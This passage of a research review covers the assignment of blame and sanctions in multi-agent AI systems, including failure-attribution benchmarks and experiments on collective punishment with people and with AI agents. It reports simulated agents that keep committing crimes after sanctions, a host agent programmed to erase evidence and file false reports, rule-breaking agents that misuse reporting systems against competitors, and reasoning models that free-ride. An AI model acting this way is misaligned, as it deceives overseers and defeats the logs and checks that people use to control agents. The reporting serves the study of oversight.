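The theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents respond to one another. Each AI agent has an autonomy score, the product of two fractions: how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest score in the loop and C the number of members. According to the main lemma, no member can predict the loop's outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares can then add up to C × (1 − Λ) at most. Completeness requires them to reach 1, which is impossible if

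Λ > 1 − 1/C.

For a loop of three, the limit is about 0.67. In an invented trading system with a score of 0.621, the shares can total up to 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, slightly more than the 1 required. If the score rises to 0.7, they can total only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility is assigned to no one. An invented hospital system, with a score of 0.175, is far below the limit. Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random systems, which behaved as the formula predicts, but they acknowledge that this tests the model's consistency, not its fit to real systems.

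Many supervisory chains have no such loop. In the deleted-records example, the task passed in one direction down the chain and ended in a deletion, so the theorem does not apply. It might apply to a coding agent that revises its work after each comment from a human reviewer. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest keeping agents from adapting to reviewers within the same round of decisions, but this could also prevent the corrections that make review worthwhile.

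Other assumptions fit real agents loosely. One is that the network of influence stays fixed, but real agents may start new agents mid-task. Another is that feedback dies down, but trading agents can amplify one another's moves. Each agent's behaviour is also assumed to be a weighted mixture of what a human would approve and what the agent would do by itself, although Tibebu and Shemtaga offer a weaker condition for systems that cannot be divided this way.

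The main lemma also has a gap. It drops the term for how common the outcome is anyway, which appears in a bound in the paper's appendix. Suppose a trading system fails in 40% of weeks. A member who understands nothing about the agents can still predict a failure with 40% confidence. Three such members could each bear up to 40% of the responsibility, which is enough to cover all of it, however autonomous the agents are.

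Rare harms cause the opposite problem. If a supervising agent and a worker agent both know that a plan has a 5% chance of wiping a database, the foreseeability condition caps their shares at 5% each, leaving 90% unassigned in a chain with no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that a legitimate division exists below the threshold avoids this by assuming that the members' predictions add up to at least one. A better rule would depend on whether the risk was worth taking. Someone who knowingly runs a 5% risk of disaster to save a few minutes deserves more than 5% of the blame if the disaster happens.

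The theorem is therefore weak evidence that blame can no longer be assigned once agents reach a particular level of autonomy. It is more useful for showing that the impossibility depends on requiring individual shares of responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility disappears if only the group as a whole must have affected the outcome.

### Finding the responsible agent in a log

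Every formula so far assumes that the facts are known. Reid and colleagues list three reasons why an investigator may fail to establish them. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete but the decisive step may be hard to identify. The third reason is diffuse causation, where the harm arose from many individually reasonable actions and no decisive step exists. Better records help with the first two problems, but in diffuse causation only the whole set of participating agents can be the cause.

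*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test of how well software identifies the decisive step. Its dataset, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 teams of language-model agents. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, and experts designed one by hand. Three specialists labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it went wrong. This took them about 84 hours for 184 cases, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers.

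The labels follow a version of the but-for test. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. In the deleted-records example, correcting either the worker agent's search rule or the supervising agent's approval would have saved the data. The search rule came first, so the worker agent would get all the blame.

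Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to identify which agent made the mistake and at which step. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, averaging 53.5% accuracy. Random guessing scored 29% on the algorithm-built teams and 12% on the hand-designed one. Going through the log step by step worked best for finding the exact mistake, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods was close to zero.

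Although many of its verdicts on individual failures were wrong, each method correctly identified the agent in the hand-designed team that failed most often overall.

Models and methods have since improved, and *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution as nearly saturated for runs with only one agent, but teams remain harder. In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reported that its method, which traces how a mistake spreads from one agent to the next, had the best step accuracy among the methods it compared on both parts of Who&When. Every method was still much worse at finding the faulty step than at naming the responsible agent. Newer tests also come closer to a real investigation. *BLADE* (2026) covers three kinds of agent team, withholds the correct answer to the task and removes data that would reveal where the experimenters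 had planted an error.

Some of the apparent inaccuracy comes from requiring a single answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assumes that one failure can have several valid explanations. It sampled a model's answers repeatedly and compared them with a range of expert judgments. The model did well on this test, whereas step-level results on Who&When were near random.

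*AUDITA* (2026) challenges the labels themselves. It assesses whether each agent had a duty, breached it and so contributed to the harm, using a graded measure based on Chockler and Halpern's. Across three sets of failures, 138 of 145 incidents were the joint fault of an agent that produced an answer and an agent that combined the answers. In 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent whose role was to verify or coordinate said nothing during the decisive error and did not receive the label. Silence does not prove negligence, since the agent may have had no way to notice the error. But a sanctions system that relied on such labels would seldom examine the supervising agents.

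A few researchers now use data that allow for shared fault. *ASCon* (2026) tests its method on Aegis-Bench, a set of more than 9,000 runs in which several agents may be faulty in several ways. *POIROT* (2026) has the agents audit their own team's failures. This approach may work for debugging, but it may work less well once a sanction gives the agents' operators a reason to shift blame.

### Acting on the verdict

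Alqithami (2025) simulated a system that detects and corrects breaches of rules in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*. The agents were simple programs that learned by trial and error, not language models. In one game they requested shares of a limited resource, and in the other they contributed to a common pot. Taking too much or contributing too little broke a rule. The system, called the Adaptive Accountability Framework, logged what the agents did, raised an alarm when breaches increased and scored each agent's responsibility with an approximation of the Shapley value. It could then lower an agent's reward or change its decision rule directly.

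Across 87,480 runs, Alqithami measured the share of actions that broke the rule, the agents' total reward, how unequal the results were and how long detection took. Adding the framework to the same learning programs reduced breaches in 96% of the 324 settings. The median reduction was 11.9%, and total reward hardly changed. With 50 agents sharing a resource, the breach rate was still 63%, down from 75%, and allocations became slightly more unequal. With 500 agents and no saboteurs, the reduction was only 1.5%.

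One test compared the full framework with versions that had parts switched off. With ten agents, the breach rate was 52% without the framework and 41% with all of it. Patches to the agents' decision rules achieved 41% on their own, while the rate stayed at 52% with penalties alone or without the responsibility scores. Alqithami concludes that local penalties are enough to control the system, but these results suggest that nearly all of the improvement came from the patches, and that the scores mattered because they showed which agents to patch. A hard limit on requests eliminated breaches by design and produced a higher total reward than the framework.

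In some runs, Alqithami made up to 10% of the agents misbehave from step 200 onwards. The median delay before an alarm was 71 steps. When 10% of the agents misbehaved, attribution to the top-ranked agent was 97% accurate, excluding cases where the framework produced no score. This is much better than the Who&When figures, but the tasks are very different. An agent that keeps misbehaving leaves far more evidence than one that makes a single bad decision in a long log.

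### One culprit or several

Unreliable attribution is a weaker argument for sanctioning everyone than it seems. Suppose software identifies the right one of four agents 53.5% of the time, and the culprit's company should lose 12 on average. Fining the company whose agent the software picks 22.4 achieves this, and costs innocent companies a combined 0.465 × 22.4 = 10.4 per incident on average. Fining all four companies 12 costs the three innocent ones a combined 36. If there is one culprit and no ceiling on penalties, fining one company costs innocent companies less whenever the software does better than chance. A low ceiling can reverse this, as it did when the client could trace few breaches.

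In many failures, more than one agent is at fault. If a worker agent wrote a bad rule and the supervising agent approved it without reading it, software that blames only the earlier mistake will never blame the supervising agent, however accurately it identifies that mistake. It is better to ask whether each agent had a duty, whether it could see the problem, and what it did. Investigators can often answer those questions from a log even when they can't tell which mistake was decisive. The sanction then falls on every agent that breached a duty.

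Occasionally the group is the right unit to hold responsible. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats several agents as one when doing so successfully predicts what they do together. Its example is a learning system with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how well those actions will turn out. Neither part aims directly at the real reward, but the pair behaves as if it did. Dividing blame between such parts would achieve little, so their operator should correct or restrict the whole system. When causation is diffuse, however, the agents may share no goal and may all have acted reasonably. Operators then have a reason to share the cost of repair and change how their agents interact, but no reason to mark any agent's record.

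The severity of a sanction should also depend on how many verdicts support it. Zhang and colleagues' methods were poor at judging single failures and better at finding the agent that failed most often. One verdict against the worker agent might therefore justify a temporary limit on deletions, but permanent removal should require a pattern across several incidents, preferably one that a different model or a human investigator also finds.

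## Experiments with people

In theory, a group penalty works when members can influence one another and stand to lose more from a breach than they gain. Researchers have tested group penalties on students, online volunteers and borrowers. In some experiments the penalty cut cheating by about 40%, while in others it had no effect or made cheating worse.

Much of this work uses the public goods game. Each player receives tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns most by contributing nothing and still sharing what the others put in. An agent that skips its own check and relies on its peers' checks is in much the same position.

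### A penalty that the group did not choose

Chapkovski (2021), in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, had 108 students at Columbia University play this game in fixed groups of three for 15 rounds. Each player had 20 tokens a round, and every token in the pot paid half a token to each member. In about a third of rounds, a computer checked the contributions. Under individual sanctions, a player who had put in 10 tokens or fewer lost 7. Under collective sanctions, all three players lost 7 if any of them had put in 10 or fewer. In some groups, players could then punish another member by paying 1 token to take away 2.

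| Average contribution, out of 20 | Individual sanctions | Collective sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| No peer punishment | 8.20 | 8.06 |
| Peer punishment | 11.35 | 10.03 |

Chapkovski expected players to police each other harder when they shared the penalty, and so to contribute more. Peer punishment raised contributions under both rules, but less under collective sanctions. Slightly more contributions also fell below the required level under collective sanctions than under the other rule, at 36% against 31% with peer punishment and 51% against 47% without it.

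The lower figure with peer punishment is less certain than it looks. Chapkovski's test appears to treat all 855 decisions in those two treatments as independent, although they came from only 19 groups whose members influenced one another for 15 rounds. The experiment also had no treatment without an outside sanction, so it compares collective with individual sanctions but cannot show whether collective sanctions are better than no outside sanction.

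Under either kind of sanction, the penalty was also too small to deter anyone who cared only about money. Contributing the required 11 tokens cost a player 5.5, after the player's own share of the pot, while the expected penalty for contributing nothing was 7 × 1/3, or about 2.3. Players who complied must therefore have had other reasons. Collective sanctions also had no advantage in finding offenders, because the computer's check revealed exactly what each player had contributed.

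When peer punishment was available, men contributed more under collective sanctions than under individual ones (an average of 14.7 tokens compared with 10.0), while women contributed less (8.1 compared with 12.0). But the averages imply that only eight men played under collective sanctions with peer punishment, and Chapkovski had not designed the study to compare the sexes.

### A penalty agreed in advance

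In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, Duell, Mengel and colleagues (2023) made it hard for players to tell who was free-riding. Groups of four played 50 rounds. In each round, every player received 10 tokens that they had to keep and 20 that they could either keep or contribute in full. Each contribution paid 10 tokens to every member, so players earned 50 each if everyone contributed and 30 each if nobody did. Everyone learned the group's total, but the signal about each individual's choice was wrong 40% of the time.

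The experiment had five versions, one of which had no punishment. In two others, players decided on punishment after seeing the results. In one of these, they could pay 5 tokens to take 15 from a particular player. In the other, they could vote to take 20 from everyone, themselves included. The last two versions offered the same kinds of punishment, but players had to commit to them before anyone contributed, and the penalties then followed automatically. The collective commitment took 20 from everyone if even one member failed to contribute. In both collective versions, the computer picked one player at random and followed that player's vote.

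| Version | Players contributing, last 10 rounds | Average payoff, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 34% | 36.8 |
| Individual, decided afterwards | 29% | 33.5 |
| Collective, decided afterwards | 30% | 33.7 |
| Individual, committed in advance | 50% | 35.1 |
| Collective, committed in advance if the drawn player chose it | 62% | 40.0 |

A second analysis, which used fewer groups, gave 66% and 41.5 for the figures in the last row. Collective punishment did not increase cooperation when players decided on it afterwards, but it produced the highest contributions and payoffs when they committed to it in advance. Contributions were higher than under individual commitment, but the difference was only weakly significant. Individual commitment also raised contributions, but it wasted more of the gain because the faulty signals led players to punish people who had contributed.

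The benefit of collective punishment took time to appear. Over all 50 rounds, groups without punishment earned an average of 40.0, and groups that could commit to collective punishment earned 38.8, a difference that could be due to chance. In the early rounds, players under the collective penalty often failed to coordinate, and everyone was penalized. By the final round, 94% of players in groups with the penalty in force contributed.

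Groups that want a penalty may contain more cooperative people. The random draw let Duell and colleagues separate this from the effect of the penalty, because two groups with the same number of votes in favour could end up with different rules.

| Votes in favour, out of 4 | Contributing with the penalty | Contributing without it | Payoff with the penalty | Payoff without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
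| 1 | 55% | 44% | 33.8 | 37.8 |
| 2 | 76% | 43% | 35.1 | 34.6 |
| 3 | 92% | 56% | 44.4 | 40.6 |

The penalty clearly raised contributions when two or three members had voted for it. When only one had, contributions were higher and payoffs lower with the penalty than without it, but both differences could be due to chance. Imposing a group penalty that most members oppose may therefore leave the group worse off.

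The incentives were also much stronger than in Chapkovski's experiment. A player who kept the 20 tokens gained 10 but, if everyone else had contributed, triggered a guaranteed loss of 20. Contributing was therefore better for a player who expected the others to contribute. As with Holmstrom's team contract, this no longer held for a player who expected someone else to fail.

Knowing beforehand about an automatic penalty raised contributions, though the results are often read as support for consent. Players also voted in the version where they decided on collective punishment afterwards, but only 30% contributed. Duell and colleagues did not test an automatic group penalty imposed by an outsider without a vote. They point to an earlier experiment by Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in which the experimenters imposed contracts much like Holmstrom's and contributions fell over time. That comparison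 suggests that choosing the penalty matters, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

### Lies that nobody can trace

The strongest evidence for collective punishment comes from *Testing the Effectiveness and Endorsement of Collective Punishment*, which reports six studies by Schild and colleagues with 11,020 people in Denmark, the United Kingdom and the United States. All six were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. In the four studies on dishonesty, participants privately wrote down a number, saw a random number on the screen and said whether the two matched, as Schild explains in *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few* (2026). Reporting a match earned them money, and nobody could check the answer.

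Researchers can still estimate how many people lied, because they know how often a match should occur. Suppose 10% of people should have a match by chance but 40% claim one. Of the 90% who had no match, a third must have lied. If collective punishment cut lying by 40%, a fifth of those without a match would lie, and the share of people claiming a match would fall to 28%.

Schild and colleagues found that the threat of collective punishment reduced lying by roughly 40% across the four experiments. Schild notes that studies of individual punishment have found effects of similar size. People who scored low on a personality measure of honesty and humility lied more but responded to the threat about as much as others did. People who scored high on emotionality responded more strongly, though this came from an exploratory analysis.

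Some of this reduction may come from the announcement rather than the penalty. Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues, in *The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment* (2026), gave 1,556 people a similar task under three conditions. One group faced no punishment. Another knew that everyone would lose money if dishonesty in the group exceeded a threshold, although the loss was smaller than the gain from lying. A third was told that dishonesty above the same threshold was unacceptable, but faced no penalty. Collective punishment reduced lying, but stating the expectation without a penalty reduced it even more. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a penalty can lead people to weigh costs and benefits when they might otherwise have followed the norm.

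A badly designed penalty can also increase cheating. *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task* describes two experiments at an Israeli college in 2021, in which students rolled a die in private and earned 10 shekels for each dot they reported. Honest reports should average 3.5. In the first experiment, 49 students reported an average of 4.18. The experimenters told them that many had cheated, cancelled the payment for that round and asked them to roll again. This time, everyone except those who reported a 1 would pay a fine equal to the gap between the group's average and 3.5. The average rose to 5.02. In the second experiment, 57 students received the same feedback but no threat, and their average rose only from 4.21 to 4.35.

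The way the fine was calculated explains much of this. A student who added one dot to a report gained 10 shekels but raised the average by only 1/49 of a dot, which increased the student's own fine by about 0.2 shekels. Honest students expected to pay for the others' lies and could recover the money only by lying. *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task* adds that people may feel entitled to cheat if they expect to be treated as cheaters anyway. Each experiment used one small class, so the result is more a warning about this kind of fine than a general finding about collective punishment.

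Groups can fail to avoid a collective penalty even when it is large enough to matter. In *Dishonesty as a Collective-Risk Social Dilemma* (Jiang and Villeval, 2022), 240 students in China, in groups of three or six, rolled a die three times a round for 20 rounds. If a group's reported rolls averaged 4 or more, there was a 60% chance that every member would lose the round's earnings. Groups reached that level in 58% of rounds, and 84% of players earned less than they could have expected if everyone had been honest.

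Experience did not help, since in the last ten rounds players who had just received a collective sanction reported higher numbers, perhaps to recover their losses. Reporting a higher number is rational for a player who expects the group to cross the threshold anyway. Reporting the maximum of 18 then brings an expected 18 × 0.4 = 7.2 points, while a typical honest report of 10.5 brings 4.2.

A group of three honest players would also cross the threshold by chance in 22% of rounds and lose its earnings in about 13%.

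Jiang and Villeval did not include a comparison without the sanction, so they cannot say whether it reduced lying. Under the same threat, groups of three reached the threshold in 81% of rounds when members could freely choose a number, but similar groups reached it in only 47% of rounds when they had to lie about a die roll to do so. Some of the restraint that experimenters might attribute to a group penalty is therefore reluctance to lie, which an AI agent may or may not share.

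### When the offender is easy to identify

Collective punishment may have an effect even when individual punishment is available. In *The Effect of Individual and Group Punishment on Individual and Group-Based Dishonesty*, Zickfeld and colleagues (2026) asked 702 people in the United Kingdom to report income for tax over five rounds. Some faced a 30% chance of an audit. If someone was caught, either that person or their whole group of three paid the penalty. The risk of punishment raised compliance by 14.2 percentage points. Group punishment raised it by 5.6 points more than individual punishment did, contrary to models in which people care only about their own money.

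This contradicts Chapkovski's result, although both experiments used groups of three and checked about a third of the time. One explanation is that people did not want to have others penalised for their dishonesty. Chapkovski mentions the same motive, but warns that penalising people who cooperate can discourage them, and his players had 15 rounds for this to happen, while Zickfeld and colleagues' players had five. The effect was also small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, so it might not appear in an experiment with a few dozen people in each treatment.

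### Authorities and random victims

In the experiments described so far, punishment came from a fixed rule or a vote. In an unpublished experiment from 2007, the political scientist Eric Dickson instead gave one of five group members the power to punish the others collectively. In some groups, this authority earned more when the other members contributed, and in the remaining groups, when they contributed less. Chapkovski reports that collective punishment slightly and briefly increased cooperation when the authority's interests matched the group's.

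Accounts differ on the opposite case, in which the authority wanted members to contribute less. Chapkovski describes a negative effect on cooperation, while *Collective Punishment and Cheating in the Die-Under-the-Cup Task* reports that members defied the authority and contributed more. Duell and colleagues also object that Dickson had no comparison without collective punishment, and that members could punish one another only weakly and at a high price. The experiment still suggests that people care who gains from punishing them. An operator that collected fines from other companies' agents might provoke more resistance than one that passed the money to the client.

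In *Blind Justice*, Fatas, Morales and Ubeda (2010) tested a penalty in which one randomly chosen member lost a share of the pot if the group's average contribution fell below a threshold. According to Chapkovski, players thought this unfair but cooperated considerably more. He points out that the chance of exclusion rose with the number of people breaking the rule, so players who expected more violations had more reason to cooperate. In his own experiment and in Jiang and Villeval's, by contrast, players who expected others to break the rule had less reason to follow it. A random penalty that becomes more likely with each violation might therefore prevent the breakdown of cooperation that those experiments allowed, though nobody has compared the two designs directly.

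### Loans that neighbours guarantee

Joint-liability lending offers a test outside the laboratory, with real debts and people who know each other. *Group versus Individual Liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) reports two randomised trials with a bank in the Philippines. In the first, the bank removed joint liability from some existing borrower groups. Defaults did not increase over three years, and the groups without joint liability grew larger. In the second, the bank offered joint or individual liability in new areas. Defaults again did not differ, but the bank set up fewer groups where liability was individual.

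*The Impacts of Microfinance* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2015) compared joint and individual loans in rural Mongolian villages. Joint loans led to more businesses run by women and to better-fed households, but repayment did not differ between the two kinds of loan.

These trials weaken the claim that joint liability explains the high repayment rates of lenders such as the Grameen Bank. But borrowers in the Philippines continued to meet every week under both rules, so neighbours could still see who paid, and embarrassment may have kept repayment high without joint liability. The lenders also always knew which borrower had missed a payment. Joint liability could therefore help them choose borrowers and press them to repay, but not find an unknown offender. Finding unknown offenders is the main reason to consider joint liability for AI agents.

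### What people consider fair

Most of Chapkovski's participants rated collective sanctions as unfair. Those who thought their rule was fairer also contributed more, and he takes this as one reason collective sanctions failed. But participants gave their ratings after the game, so they may have rated a rule as fairer because their group had done well under it. Players in Fatas and colleagues' experiment objected to random exclusion but still cooperated more, so a penalty can work even when players think it is unfair.

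In three experiments reported in *Why we sometimes punish the innocent* (Pereira and van Prooijen, 2018), participants supported collective punishment more when they saw the group as a tight unit. *Collective punishment depends on collective responsibility and political organization* (Pereira, Berent and colleagues, 2015) found more support when the group shared responsibility for the wrong, particularly if the group was democratic. *Understanding collective punishment*, a review of 47 studies, also lists a group's unity and how it makes decisions among the causes of collective punishment. Five agents that run on one model and share a name may look like a single unit to an angry client, even if one company's agent could not influence the others.

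In two studies of endorsement during the COVID-19 pandemic, Schild and colleagues asked people in Denmark whether the government should impose stricter rules on everyone if some citizens ignored the existing ones. Support was higher among people who followed the rules themselves and worried about the consequences for society. It was also higher among those who scored high on emotionality and those with a greater general tendency to pursue their own interests at others' expense. These answers are weak evidence about support for punishment as such, because stricter rules during a pandemic can also reduce infections.

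### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | Could the sanctioner identify the offender? | Who chose the collective sanction? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapkovski | Yes, after a check | The experimenter | No better than individual sanctions, and worse with peer punishment |
| Zickfeld and colleagues | Yes, after an audit | The experimenter | Compliance 5.6 points higher than with individual punishment |
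| Duell and colleagues | Not reliably | A randomly drawn member, in advance | 62% contributed, against 34% without punishment |
| Schild and colleagues | No | The experimenter | Lying fell by about 40% |
| *Collective Punishment and Cheating* | No | The experimenters | Average report rose from 4.18 to 5.02 |
| Jiang and Villeval | No | The experimenters | Groups risked the sanction in 58% of rounds |

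Collective punishment succeeded in some experiments and failed in others, both with and without an identifiable offender, so identifiability does not explain the pattern. None of these experiments compared the same collective sanction with and without a known offender. Duell and colleagues found that individual punishment solved the free-riding problem when signals about each player were accurate. This supports improving agents' logs before resorting to group penalties.

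The size of the penalty explains more. Breaking the rule was profitable in Chapkovski's game and in the Israeli experiment, but unprofitable under Duell and colleagues' committed penalty as long as everyone else complied. This cannot be the whole explanation, because lying fell in Xiao and colleagues' experiment even though the penalty was too small to make lying unprofitable. People also learn what others expect of them when a group penalty is announced. That effect might be strong in a single anonymous decision and wear off over 15 or 20 rounds, as players learn that others are breaking the rule. No experiment has tested this directly.

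In Jiang and Villeval's experiment, groups of six reached the threshold in about 72% of rounds, compared with 48% for groups of three, even though honest groups of six would have reached it less often than honest groups of three. The gap in average reports was clearest in the first ten rounds. Every group faced the sanction, so the comparison shows that larger groups lied more under the threat, but it doesn't show that the threat had less effect on them.

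Chapkovski found that letting players punish a peer raised contributions under both kinds of sanction, but the players could act only after the damage was done. None of the experiments let a player block a breach beforehand, as a peer with a veto over a mass deletion could. They also did not test whether a group penalty makes people report a colleague. Duell and colleagues mention a study by Carpenter, Robbett and Akbar (2017) in which profit sharing encouraged workers to report colleagues who shirked, and effort rose as a result. A shared reward may therefore produce some of the reporting that supporters of group penalties hope for, without penalizing innocent members.

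Nearly all the players were also equals. Dickson's authority could punish the others but did not assign or check their work, and Duell and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to hierarchical organisations. The experiments are therefore more informative about putting the three peers on probation than about penalising the supervising agent that approved the deletion.

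## Experiments with AI agents

Sanctions that work on people need separate tests on AI agents. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran such tests in simulated towns, fisheries and markets. In nearly all of these tests, the sanctions applied to individual agents.

### A sanctioned agent that carried on

*Guardrails Between Agents* reports four studies of a simulated town called CoordX World. Its ten agents, all running on the same Grok model, work, talk, vote and recharge their energy. They can also punch, intimidate, steal, and burn down buildings, all of which the experimenters counted as crimes. Each agent takes one turn per simulated hour.

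In Study 3, victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere in the town, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. Five runs relied on witnesses, with the chance of proof set to match police figures from New South Wales. The other five used a signed record of every action. Agents reported about a third of crimes in both sets of runs, but 42% of reports were proven in the witness runs and 92% in the signed-record runs.

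One agent, called Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. The sanctioned agent offended again after 49 of the 57 sanctions. Seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, which left little time to reoffend.

However, the sanctions were too small to make crime unprofitable. Intimidation, the most common crime, earned 80 points of Influence, which affected an agent's pay. A proven report cost the offender 210 points. Since agents reported only about a third of crimes, the expected cost was

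0.33 × 210 = 69 points with the signed record, and

0.33 × 0.486 × 210 = 34 points with witnesses.

An agent that cared only about points would have kept offending. At these reporting rates, deterring it would have required a penalty of more than about 240 points with the signed record and more than about 500 with witnesses. The study therefore does not show that penalties above those levels would fail to deter agents.

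A larger penalty might not have stopped Anchor, whose profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict" through physical confrontations. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty. Study 2 included runs in which Influence had no effect, and crime fell in three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three, so points do not seem to have been the main reason for crime. An operator would probably achieve more by rewriting the profile of an agent like Anchor than by raising the penalty.

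The other nine agents may have responded to enforcement. In Study 2, they committed 39 crimes over five runs without enforcement, 18 with witnesses and 9 with the signed record, while Anchor's crimes rose from 152 to about 250 under both kinds of enforcement. The sanctions themselves can explain little of the drop among the nine, because agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime and reported few. But every agent's prompt included an announcement that reported crimes could lead to sanctions. As with Xiao and colleagues' human participants, the announcement may have mattered more than the penalty. Results varied so much between runs that this is only a possibility.

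All four studies used one model family, which the experimenters chose because a Grok model had produced the most violent town in an earlier simulation. The runs lasted two or three simulated days, too short for reputations to develop. The three authors also designed the software they were testing. To limit bias, they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

Reporting was also risky. Offenders in Study 3 committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. A firm that wants its agents to report one another may therefore need to hide the reporter's identity from the accused.

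When the software refused every criminal action, there were no crimes in any of the eight runs. This is containment, and it worked regardless of Anchor's goals. Partial limits were less reliable. In one run that allowed a fixed number of each crime, agents used up the allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. Similarly, removing the worker agent's ability to delete records might achieve little if the agent can still overwrite them.

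### False reports and dishonest judges

Agents can also misuse a system of sanctions. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, agents competed at marketing products on social media, answering chatbot users and fishing a shared lake. In each run, half the agents were well behaved and half tended to break the rules, either because the experimenters had trained them on unrelated bad material, such as insecure code, or because their prompts encouraged ruthless competition. Any agent could report another, and the only sanction was removal.

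Simple versions of this reporting system failed because badly behaved agents used it against their competitors. When every report led to removal, well-behaved agents in the marketing and chatbot settings disappeared nearly as fast as agents trained on bad material.

In the fishery, by contrast, the agents trained on bad material filed mostly accurate reports. One agent's overfishing reduces everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. This partly supports Levinson's argument that members with a shared stake will police one another. But agents prompted to win at all costs filed many false reports even there, so a shared stake did not by itself ensure accurate reporting.

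The most reliable design gives each agent a score based on its past reports:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that a checking model confirmed, f is the number it rejected, and k sets how heavily a rejected report counts. A new agent starts at 2/3. With k = 3, an agent with two confirmed and two rejected reports scores 4/14, or 0.29, and an agent with ten of each scores about 0.07. If every report counted equally, an agent with ten of each would score 12/23, or 0.52, and could keep mixing true and false reports indefinitely without losing much influence.

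Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total against the accused. The checking model examines the accused only when the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, but it takes three from agents that score 0.29.

The experimenters measured how well each design removed rule-breakers while sparing other agents, on a scale where 1 is no better than chance. The escalating design scored between 1.77 and 4.47, and came first or second in 11 of 12 settings. Another design, which removed any agent whose report failed the check, scored 6.83 in one setting but only 0.72 in another. This was partly because well-behaved agents also make mistaken reports, so an operator that punishes every mistaken report may lose its honest reporters.

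The escalating penalties apply only to false reporting, not to rule-breaking in general, and they reduce an agent's influence without removing the agent. The experiment tested containment by measuring whether the system removed the right agents, but it did not measure whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better.

A good scoring rule does not help if the judge is dishonest. In Study 4 of *Guardrails Between Agents*, the ten agents belonged to three organisations, one of which, the host, ran the town, blocked crimes and judged reports. In one version, the experimenters programmed the host to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, erased the evidence and filed false reports against agents from the other organisations. Over five runs, the host's agents committed 71 crimes, and none of the 42 complaints against them was upheld. All 55 false reports were upheld, and each led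 to a sanction on an innocent agent.

In another version, the other organisations checked every action and every report against their own copies of the record. With these checks, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. This result supports giving clients their own copy of the logs before a firm starts sanctioning other companies' agents.

The agents did little to protect themselves from the cheating host. No agent proposed removing any member of the host's organisation, although the rules allowed it and Leibo and colleagues expect agents to shun wrongdoers. But agents from the other two organisations filed 24 complaints on the second day, up from 3 on the first, even though none had succeeded. Two simulated days may be too short for agents to organise a boycott.

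### Punishment that costs the punisher

In the public goods game, people contribute more when they can pay to punish one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compares language models with people in experiments where this option raised final contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens out of 20. Language models have mostly not shown this effect.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve freely downloadable models in several games. In the public goods game, groups of four agents played ten rounds, and each agent received 20 points per round. In one version, an agent could spend one point to deduct three from another. The option to punish lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models for which the two versions could be compared, by as much as 53% of the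 20-point endowment.

Contributions fell more among models that spent more on punishment. The punishment may have caused the decline or been a response to it. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

Punishment also had little to correct in some groups. In the game without punishment, human contributions usually decline over the rounds, but most of these models contributed more at the end than at the start, and several finished at or near the maximum. All the models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Some also reacted to irrelevant details. In another game, swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Whether a sanction works may therefore depend on how the prompt is worded.

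Teo tested six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5. Giving the agents the option to punish lowered final contributions slightly at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Three of the models tended to punish the agents that contributed most, while the largest tended to punish those that contributed least. The evidence about whom the models punished is weak, because this pattern changed with the wording of the prompt and the software recorded any answer it could not read as no punishment.

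Teo uses level-k theory to suggest why the models did not react as people do. In this theory, a level-0 player ignores what others might do, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. Teo argues that a model settles on a level that suits the type of game and stays there without revising its expectations after each round. The largest model contributed more when its prompt gave the game no fixed end, but nearly always contributed its usual amount even when the prompt announced the final round. If Teo is right, a penalty in one round will do little to change such a model's expectations for the next.

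Models trained to reason before answering may respond more to incentives, though not always in helpful ways. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents played a public goods game with costly sanctions. Ordinary models contributed 69% to 94%, while reasoning models from OpenAI's o1 and o3 series contributed 27% to 63%. The reasoning models worked out that they could earn more by free-riding. According to *Guardrails Between Agents*, these models also often chose not to join the institution that imposed sanctions.

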